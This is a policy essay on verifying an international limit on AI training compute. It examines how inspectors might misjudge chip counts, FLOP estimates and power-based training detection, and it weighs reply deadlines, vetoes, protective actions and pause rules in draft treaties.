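Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training could misread a site's chip register, logs or power readings even if the state were honest. Under a hypothetical agreement that bans training runs above 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the secretariat might draft three main kinds of finding: that a state has an undeclared cluster of AI chips, that a run exceeded the limit, or that a site's logs do not match the declared work.

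| Draft finding | Innocent error | Evidence that would settle it | Whether the state could show it without revealing secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared cluster | The register counts moved or scrapped chips twice | Serial numbers and the chips themselves | Mostly, though inspectors learn how many chips it has and where |
| Undeclared cluster | The machines do scientific work, or belong to several owners | A visit, leases and a test of what the machines run | Usually at a civilian site, less easily at a military one |
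| Run above the limit | Inspectors assumed the wrong number format | The run's settings, checked on a few chips | Probably, if secure hardware reports only the format |
| Run above the limit | Inspectors added several runs together | The parameters with which each run started | Only on equipment that both sides trust |
| Logs do not match declared work | Running a finished model looked like training | The same work, repeated while inspectors measure | Largely, since a power meter does not record users' prompts |
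| Logs do not match declared work | A sensor failed, or inspectors' reference recordings were incomplete | A second meter or a new recording | Yes |

### Chips that seem to be missing

A state's register lists 10,000 chips at one data centre. In May the operator moves 1,500 of them to a second site and scraps 300 failed chips, but nobody updates the first site's entry. Inspectors who visit in June count 8,200 and might suspect that the other 1,800 are running somewhere undeclared. If the second site has registered the 1,500 chips it received, the register also counts them twice.

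Checking serial numbers would resolve most of this in an afternoon. The 300 scrapped chips are harder to verify, because a recycling firm's receipt is weaker evidence than the chips themselves. An operator would be wise to keep failed chips until inspectors have seen them.

An itemised list would make such errors easier to find than a total alone. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes confidential reports on chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants send the IAEA. Krawec considers this hard to achieve for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. Inspectors could also install security cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest cameras mainly to check that declared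 chips stay where they are. Footage of the lorries in May would support the operator's account.

Inspectors could also mistake a building full of chips for one large cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. If ten unrelated companies each rent 400 chips in the same building, the site looks from outside like a cluster of 4,000, but the state could use the leases to help show that the chips are controlled separately.

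### Runs that look too large

Chips store numbers in different formats and calculate much faster in some than in others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's A100 chip that range from 19.5 trillion operations a second in an ordinary 32-bit format to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. At peak speed, ten thousand A100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days in a common 16-bit format, but only half as many in a format called TF32. If a developer had used TF32, an inspector who assumed the 16-bit format would estimate twice as many operations as the chips could have performed, and could report a violation even though the developer had stayed well within the limit.

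The count also depends on whether inspectors include every operation the chips execute or only those the model requires. Developers often repeat some calculations to save memory. If a run requires 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the software repeats the whole first stage of each step, the chips execute about 8 × 10²⁴. Whether the run breaks the limit depends on how the agreement defines a FLOP, so the state would be disputing the rule rather than correcting a fact. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, avoided one such dispute by setting its reporting threshold in "integer or floating-point operations".

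The state could prove which format it used by handing over its code, but few developers would agree to that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes confidential computing, in which protected hardware can confirm specific facts about a job without exposing the code or data. It also describes chips that sign their own meter readings, so inspectors can tell where a reading came from. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government, so inspectors might reject a valid proof because it came from the state's own hardware.

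Inspectors could also add together runs that the agreement treats separately. Suppose a developer does four training runs of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one after another on the same cluster. If each starts from fresh random parameters, the runs produce four models under the limit, but if each later run continues from the parameters the previous one ended with, they produce a single model that exceeds it, at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The job log may show four entries in either case. Snapshots of the parameters saved during training would show which happened, but anyone who copied them would have the developer's model.

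Crashes cause a smaller error of the same type. When a run fails, engineers restart it from the last snapshot, so some steps appear in the log twice. The restart record should be enough to correct the error.

### Work that looks like training

In each training step, a model processes some data, works backwards to calculate how its parameters should change, and then updates them. Running a finished model, called inference, involves only the first stage. The difference usually shows in a chip's power use, and several recent experiments have measured how reliably software can detect it.

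The largest test covered nine models of Nvidia chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using thirty-second samples of 1,396 runs, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They tested it on runs that had not been used to develop it. However, they had disguised many of the training runs as other work, and they report no errors on new runs when the test included only undisguised work. The false alarms may therefore result largely from making the software sensitive enough to detect disguised training.

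Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, and they also tested it on models it had not been trained on. The 97% figure combines all types of error, so it does not show how often honest work would be mistaken for training.

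Averages like these hide that some honest work is mistaken for training almost every time. Before a chatbot answers, it reads the user's prompt, which uses a chip much more intensively than writing the answer does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings of a chip reading prompts. The ordinary version mistook 2.4% of the recordings for training, while the version they had strengthened against disguised training mistook all of them.

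Simple rules for identifying training do worse. Rahman and Tajdari tried to identify it from the amount of arithmetic a job does for each byte of memory it moves. Of 286 set-ups that did no training, 101 fell within the training range. They chose these set-ups as hard cases, so the share of such errors might be lower in an ordinary data centre.

The published figures for whole sites come from simulation. Large training runs make a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternately calculate and exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that checks for this rhythm. When the operator hid nothing, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an inspectorate that acted on each alarm separately would question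 an innocent site about three times a day. When the simulation combined each day's readings into a single test with a stricter threshold, it produced only 3 false alarms in 2,000 days.

Other regular work could produce the same rhythm, including servers that only read prompts, bulk testing of a finished model, and scientific programs that repeat a cycle. A chip's own power control can also produce it, though Kimpson and colleagues expect that to matter less at a large site. They suggest that inspectors keep a list of known false signals for each facility, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. An inspected state could add to the list when inspectors first set up their meter, which would let it answer some findings before inspectors draft them.

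None of these experiments measured a working data centre with thousands of chips. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's test had eight chips. There seem to be no published error rates for estimating a run's FLOP or for counting a state's chips.

### When the inspectors' own recordings are wrong

Inspectors could record a site's declared work and then flag anything different, instead of looking for training. Kimpson tested this on one H200 chip with a small model. The method wrongly flagged 0.6% of the periods when the chip was generating text and 0.1% of idle periods. But when Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. If an operator declared that its chips read prompts, generate text and sit idle, but inspectors recorded only the text generation, the state could correct that mistake by pointing to its own declaration.

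Recordings from a single session also go out of date quickly. In a rougher check, a reference made in about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same type of work on other days. If alarms start soon after the inspectors' visit but the work hasn't changed, a state's engineers could reasonably ask for new recordings over several days.

A faulty meter is easier to detect if there is a second one to compare it with. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power use that a desktop computer's chip reported with readings from a plug at the wall. For 13 ordinary types of work, the wall reading rose by about 0.97 watts for each watt that the chip reported. If the readings from two meters at a data centre stopped rising and falling together, engineers could test both meters without learning anything about the model, but they could not recover data that the faulty meter had already failed to record.

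Kimpson compares an alarm from this method to a nuclear anomaly because the alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The alarm sounded almost continuously during undeclared computing unrelated to AI.

### How replies change a year of alarms

In another invented example, an inspectorate carries out 10,000 checks a year, of which 10 involve violations. Its tests detect 90% of violations and raise a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. It therefore gets 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

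The inspected states then reply. If their replies clear 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clear 10% of the real violations, about 18 flags remain, and nearly half of them (8) are real. The governing body has far fewer cases to consider, but it misses about one more violation.

That result depends on violators being much worse than innocent states at explaining themselves. In the next table, violators give better explanations and everything else stays the same.

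| Real alarms wrongly cleared | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share of remaining flags that are real | Violations missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replies | 100 | 9 | 8% | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.1 | 45% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% | 9.1 |

In the last row, a violator's explanation succeeds as often as an innocent state's, so the remaining flags are no more likely to be real than before the replies. The secretariat could have got the same result by discarding nine flags in ten at random. Replies multiply the odds that a flag is real by the share of real flags that remain after a reply, divided by the share of false ones that remain. This ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the second row and 0.1/0.1 = 1 in the last.

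The secretariat might not notice the difference. It would clear about 91 of the 109 flags in the second row and 98 in the last, so its record would look slightly better in the year it missed nearly everything. Most nuclear anomalies seem to be innocent too, and officials who usually hear good explanations may stop testing them.

In practice, alarms would also be less independent than this arithmetic assumes. If the software mistakes prompt-reading for training, a company that runs a popular chatbot will trigger it repeatedly. One well-tested explanation could then clear dozens of flags at once, but if the secretariat accepted "it was reading prompts" as a standard answer without a test, it could also clear several real violations. The number of false alarms could also be higher. At the 3.06% rate in Rahman and Tajdari's test, there would be about 306 instead of 100, though their rate is for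 thirty-second samples, not whole inspections.

### From a question to an intrusive check

An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out what inspectors could do when their evidence is inconclusive. Baker and colleagues start with a simple request for clarification, which they think could resolve some cases. They also cite earlier arms control research that favours a permanent commission of experts from all the parties to deal with ambiguities promptly. Such a commission might be especially useful under a bilateral agreement, where there may be no independent secretariat to request clarification.

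If the state's answer is not enough, inspectors could carry out a focused investigation of the suspicious site by checking more chips, interviewing more staff or testing a larger part of the declared work. Baker and colleagues compare this to the IAEA's practice of re-establishing a nuclear plant's inventory, which is slow and expensive, and they see the expense as an incentive for states to keep good records. Charging the state is fair when an operator forgot to update its chip register, but less so when the inspectors forgot to record idle time. An agreement could make the inspectorate pay in such cases.

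Inspectors could next use more intrusive checks. A compliance test would normally output only "yes" or "no", to reveal as little as possible, but with the state's cooperation inspectors could ask it for more detail. People could also examine the records directly, starting with the developer's own employees and possibly ending with inspectors reading its code. Baker and colleagues accept that reading the code would breach confidentiality, and warn that even a few kilobytes of output could give away an algorithm. A dispute over number formats should never need to go that far, because a yes-or-no answer settles it.

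In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation in progress on the declared machines, but at a high economic cost.

The last option is a partial penalty for an unresolved finding, meant to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones. That reasoning makes sense for a state with many unresolved findings, but applying the penalty as a general rule would be unjust. In the example with 18 remaining flags, 10 are false even after the states have replied, so penalizing every unresolved flag would punish innocent states more often than guilty ones.

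### Weighing plutonium again and running a program again

A nuclear inspector who doubts a measurement can often repeat it. Plutonium that an operator says is stuck in a pipe should still be there next week, and a second laboratory can analyse a duplicate sample. Krawec notes that many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material. A finished computation leaves no comparable material to measure, and the chips that ran it look the same as before and are reused for other work.

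The comparison holds best for undeclared clusters, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can recount. It is weakest for a training run above the limit, because most of the remaining evidence is logs, settings and snapshots, and the state or its companies control nearly all of it. Even an honest state with complete and accurate records may struggle to convince anyone that it didn't write them afterwards.

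Power recordings from the inspectors' own meters would be an important exception. If inspectors keep the raw recording, both sides can analyse it again with better software. The state could receive a copy, much as it can keep part of every sample under the chemical weapons rules. Neither side can check the software's result if inspectors keep only that result and not the recording.

Running part of the program again is the nearest thing to a second measurement. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The state would then try to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order" because each side would have to be confident that the other could not use it to steal a model.

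A program that a state has declared honestly may also give a different result when inspectors re-run it. Baker and colleagues list several causes for finished models. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. Some programs make random choices, and some models process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Operators can prevent most of these differences by recording the random choices, repeating whole groups of requests together and using whole-number arithmetic. Developers can make training repeatable too, as Google DeepMind did for its first Gemini model. But if an operator has not prepared for a re-run, inspectors would have to allow a margin of error, as nuclear inspectors do when they balance plutonium accounts.

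A re-run also needs the original data, which might include medical records or classified intelligence. Storing the data costs only about 0.01% as much as processing them with a large model, but keeping them puts privacy at risk. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could keep such data for a short time, perhaps days, especially when inspectors have found no discrepancy. That protects users, but it can leave an honest state without a defence. If an operator deletes its users' prompts after a week and inspectors first ask about them in the third week, nobody can repeat the work. Inspectors would need to raise concerns while the data still exist, and the operator would then have to stop deleting them immediately.

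## Reply deadlines and the speed of AI training

A state with a fixed number of days to answer a finding about a training run may be able to finish the run before the deadline. Whether it can depends mainly on how many chips it has. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a common 16-bit format. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips, 3 days on 10,000 and 7 hours on 100,000.

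| Chips | Time for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs possible in 5 days | In 10 days | In 20 days | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 17 | 34 | 68 | 103 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer another government's question. In that time, a state with 10,000 chips could complete three prohibited training runs and be well into a fourth.

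The table assumes that inspectors ask their question when the run starts. If they notice the run halfway through, only half the time is left. The assumption that chips reach 40% of their peak speed is also fairly cautious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes 50% of the chip's peak speed in an 8-bit format, which is higher. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the run in only 28 hours.

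Better algorithms shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 10,000 chips that need three days to train a model this year would train an equally capable one in one day next year and in eight hours the year after.

The end of the run matters because the trained model is easy to copy. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under three minutes. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a prohibited run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

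However, the fastest clusters are the hardest to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about the same size, or 10 megawatts. A secret cluster would therefore probably have fewer than 10,000 chips and need at least three days to finish the training run. A five-day reply deadline would still give a cluster with more than about 5,900 chips enough time to finish. A site with 100,000 chips could finish within hours, but inspectors would almost certainly know about it and could be there before the run began.

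### Five days to answer, 24 hours to open the door

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A Coalition Technical Body would act as the secretariat. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing body, the Executive Council.

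Under Article XI, a government that suspects another notifies that government, the Director-General and the Council at the same time. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. With 10,000 chips, it could complete half of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in those 36 hours.

The deadline is even less suited to the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed when the agreement began. This limit is a tenth of the main one, and 1,000 chips could reach it in three days, or 10,000 chips in seven hours.

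Scher and colleagues chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they concede that "even this figure may need to be adjusted downward". MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limit.

Under Article X, any member with credible information can ask for a challenge inspection without waiting for the inspected state's answer. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Until then, officials from a member state can inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. These checks might catch somebody carrying out chips, but they would not stop anyone from sending a model over a network. The 24 hours start only once the Council has agreed to the inspection, and Article X sets no deadline for its decision.

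Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. The Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent a long argument over whom to send while a training run continues. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

Articles X to XII contain no draft-report stage, no comment period and no observer. The inspected state's formal answer may therefore come before the inspection, before the state knows what inspectors will find. If it disagreed with their results, its best option would probably be to raise a "concern" under Article XI, which covers any question about how members implement the agreement. This would be an improvised right of reply, and the Council would not have to wait for it.

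The United States and China would hardly need an observer, because the Technical Body must give both of them everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, without filtering it. A third country would have no right to this information, whether it had requested the inspection or was the one being inspected. France, for example, could be accused on the basis of measurements that the United States and China had read but it had not been shown.

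Another paragraph of Article X requires inspectors to protect the inspected state's secrets and to pass the Council only information relevant to the agreement. This is hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing, since the Council's two initial members are the same two governments. The protection would work only if inspectors also kept irrelevant information from the Technical Body.

An honest state might reply less fully because its answer could expose sensitive information. The best answer to a question about a gap in a data centre's logs may be a complete record of what the chips were doing. Daley points out that even summary data can reveal how fast a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better tools. A government might therefore raise a concern partly to get the information in the reply.

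### Who can block a finding

The draft protects the United States and China much better than its five-day deadline suggests. They are the only two members of the Council, which approves challenge inspections by consensus, so neither could have the other inspected without its agreement. The same rule applies to all "proactive" decisions, which presumably include finding that a state has broken the agreement. If so, either power could veto a finding against itself, while every other state would have only its right to reply. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, neither the accuser nor the accused votes on whether to stop an inspection.

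The veto would matter less at declared sites, where inspectors would already be present. The draft also relies heavily on the two countries' own intelligence services. But if China suspected a secret American cluster and the United States refused an inspection, China would have little recourse under the agreement except sanctions or force.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a separate version of the treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Council has 15 members and can approve an inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. The inspectors work for a new international agency, and Article X does not require the agency to pass everything to two governments. If the agency decides that a declared run breaks the treaty, it must give all members enough information to judge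 for themselves.

This version would treat accused states more equally, though the great powers would probably find it harder to accept. It keeps the 36-hour and five-day limits, and its Articles X to XII also don't provide for a draft report, a comment period or an observer.

The web version gives the agency much longer to respond than it gives an accused state. When a government reports a planned run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency has 30 days to respond and can extend that repeatedly, although the government can appeal against excessive delay. The difference is reasonable because nobody is training the model while the agency considers the plan. Arguments before a run starts can take weeks without creating any danger, but once training is under way they might have to finish in hours.

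Approval in advance moves much of the dispute to that safer stage, but it also makes obstruction possible. Under the institute's draft, either an American or a Chinese inspector can withhold approval, and Article IV sets no deadline and allows no appeal. A developer in a third country could therefore wait indefinitely because of a quarrel unrelated to its model.

### When a mistaken finding can lead to force

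Article XII of both texts permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member can act if there is credible evidence that somebody is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Article II makes it easier to argue that somebody is doing so, because members "shall" assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without explicit authorisation.

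Suppose the Technical Body has approved a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors assume the wrong number format, estimate 1.2 × 10²⁴ and conclude that the operator far exceeded its declaration. The run now appears both unauthorised and over the limit, so the agreement presumes that the operator wants to build superintelligence. Another government could then cite the estimate as evidence for attacking the data centre. This example follows from reading Articles II and XII together, though Scher and colleagues do not give it themselves.

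Under the draft's safeguards, force should be a last resort, normally used only after sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacking state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

But this order does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that will finish in three days is time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most cases in which governments would consider an attack. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise misuse, but the United States or China could presumably veto the result if it were the attacker. Other members may not retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

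A review also cannot restore a destroyed data centre. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million. Anyone in the building could also be hurt or killed.

Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves regardless of a treaty's terms. Their precedents include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. In their view, explicit rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse easier to limit. They hope their timetable is fast enough "for parties to wait for rulings before taking Protective Actions".

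A short deadline can protect the accused state as well as its accuser, because a government that expects an answer on Friday may wait until then before using force. This works less well if the ruling depends on the accused state's consent. The draft would be safer if a government had to present its specific evidence to the accused state before using force, even if the state had only a few hours to answer. An exception might still be necessary where a warning would let someone copy the model, but the attacker should then have to justify the exception as well as the attack.

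### Alarms without an accuser

A challenge inspection usually needs a government willing to make an accusation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal from Uppsala University's arms control centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that governments historically have not requested such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They would therefore have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

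A global network would monitor power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and readings that companies supply voluntarily. Inspectors would visit a site if the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important sites. A new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW would run the system. The proposal draws on a database of past treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

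Automatic triggers would save the time a council spends deciding whether to act, and no government could veto them. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not mention a right of reply. They warn of a "speed mismatch", meaning that AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months and make inspection rules obsolete, but they do not address training runs that finish before anybody can answer a question.

Automatic alarms probably make a reply more necessary. A government that requests an inspection has at least considered the evidence and may be embarrassed if it is wrong, which gives it a reason for restraint that software lacks. Even at the rate in Kimpson's simulation, 3 false alarms in 2,000 days, 100 honest sites would produce about 55 a year, more than enough to use up the 20 inspections a year that the institute's draft allows in one country.

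A sensible compromise would let an alarm trigger questions and access but never count as a finding. The inspected state should receive the reading that set off the alarm, because it cannot explain an anomaly without knowing what was detected. A guilty operator could use those readings to learn how to avoid the next alarm, but the secretariat could reduce that risk by disclosing the time, place and type of reading while keeping the exact threshold secret.

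### A hearing that protects companies

EU law already gives AI companies, though not states, a right of reply. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider of a general-purpose AI model and give the provider an opportunity to be heard before imposing a fine. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to learn from.

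Article 101 sets no number of days for the company's answer. That works for fines, which are no less effective if the Commission imposes them a month later. But a treaty that copied only this article would give a state time to finish a training run.

The rule for urgent measures is a more useful template. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. Article 94 of the Act takes the provider's procedural rights from the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to be heard before acting. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Additional Protocol's rules for urgent access to nuclear sites work in much the same way.

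Companies can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine, a remedy that an inspected state would probably lack. The case for making the review after an urgent measure automatic is stronger if a treaty has no comparable court.

### Stopping a run before judging it

A guilty government gains from every extra day of argument while the suspected training run continues. Pausing the run removes that gain, because delay then costs the operator money and brings the model no closer to completion. The state can then have several weeks to find its records, and an honest one will usually want to answer sooner.

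Under the institute's draft, the Technical Body can pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities, and a state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it until the Body approves. But this duty to halt would not cover a disputed accusation, because a state that denies exceeding the limits has not "discovered" anything. The IAEA Board has a broader power to demand urgent action during a dispute, and an AI agreement could include a similar one.

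One objection to these pauses is that most alarms may be false. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their cost estimates. At that price, a one-day pause on 10,000 chips wastes $480,000 of computing, and a five-day pause wastes $2.4 million. With about 100 false alarms a year, as in the earlier example, five-day pauses at sites of this size would waste about $240 million a year.

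Even so, a one-day pause could be worth its cost. With 8% of alarms correct, there are 11.5 false alarms for each real one, so pausing is worthwhile if stopping a real violation prevents more than about $5.5 million of harm. Governments that had signed such a treaty would presumably put the harm far higher. The stronger objection is that the same chips might be running a hospital's software or a chatbot with millions of users, and the losses from interrupting these services could greatly exceed the chips' rental price.

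A pause therefore does not have to switch everything off. Scher and colleagues note that current training methods need much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could restrict those connections and leave the chips able to answer users' questions. This would take time at an unprepared site, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the restriction ineffective. If operators installed switchable connections in advance, though, inspectors could stop training in minutes without interrupting most other services.

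Extra monitoring is milder still, but it does not prevent a run from finishing. A computation budget could fix that. If inspectors thought a run had used between 4 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ FLOP, they could let it continue until their higher estimate reached 10²⁴ FLOP. On 10,000 chips, the state would have 14 hours to prove the lower figure before the run had to stop. If it succeeded, the run could continue for 42 hours from the time of the original estimate. Neither treaty text contains such a rule. Inspectors would need a reliable upper estimate to apply it, and an operator who had tampered with the meters could exceed the limit during monitoring.

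None of these measures would stop an undeclared cluster that inspectors had not found. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once all the chips are in monitored facilities, inspectors can cut the power from a single point and check that it stays off. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. Immediate access would have to be the first interim measure for a suspected secret site.

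Someone must also be able to order a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any member can halt development by withholding its key. That would be fast, but it would let a government stop a rival's legitimate work whenever it liked. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. In an agreement with only two parties, however, this would give the accused state a veto.

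A time limit could solve much of this problem. The secretariat could order a pause of up to three days on its own authority. The pause would then end unless the governing body extended it without the accused state's vote. The institute's draft already lets the Director-General act alone to change the training limits for thirty days in an emergency. A hostile official might order one short pause after another, so the agreement should require new evidence for each.

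Preserving records is the least harmful interim measure, and should probably start when inspectors ask their first question. It would cover logs, settings, snapshots of the model and the inspectors' raw power recordings. To protect private data and trade secrets, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypted storage in the data owner's country, or keeping only a random sample. Inspectors could choose the sample from digital fingerprints of the files, without seeing their contents. An operator that had already given inspectors those fingerprints could not easily change the files later without being detected.

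The state should also be able to check how inspectors handle what they collect. Daley wants inspected parties to have auditable evidence of what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that some leakage is unavoidable. A treaty could require everyone to delete the preserved data once a case is closed, although no state could be sure that a foreign intelligence service had complied.

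Live runs and past conduct need different deadlines. For a live run, the state might have a few hours to say what the job is and whether inspectors can see it. It could have 30 days to argue about how to count the FLOP, whether an exemption applies or whether the limit changed after the run began. That last argument could easily arise under the institute's draft, because an emergency change takes effect immediately and Article III does not exempt runs already under way.

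A few hours may be too short for an honest government to reply, especially at night or on a public holiday. Many states answer even the IAEA's routine questions late. The rules could require countries with large clusters to keep an engineer and an official on call, which would cost little compared with the chips. If a country still missed the deadline, the consequence should be a pause, not a finding of guilt. A guilty state might claim that a live run had already finished, but inspectors could check the claim against the site's power use.

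Baker and colleagues observe that detecting violations a few hours sooner may have limited value if clarification and political discussion take days. That is true under the procedures they have in mind, but it is also a reason to speed them up. If inspectors can order a pause without waiting for the discussion, detecting a violation a few hours sooner can allow them to stop training before the model is finished.

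Compensation would make a pause easier for an innocent state to accept, but Articles X to XII of the institute's draft do not provide any. A treaty could pay the rental value of the idle chips, about $1.4 million for 10,000 H100s over three days. Lost profits would be much harder to measure, and an operator could exaggerate them.

The main objection is that a secretariat with a limited budget might avoid ordering pauses it would have to pay for. The money could come from a separate fund to which all members contribute in proportion to their registered chips, so that pauses would not reduce the money available for inspectors' salaries. Some operators might also provoke false alarms to collect payment for chips they had no use for. The fund should therefore pay nothing when missing records or unreported changes at the site caused the alarm, and less than the full rental price if the chips were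 idle before the pause.
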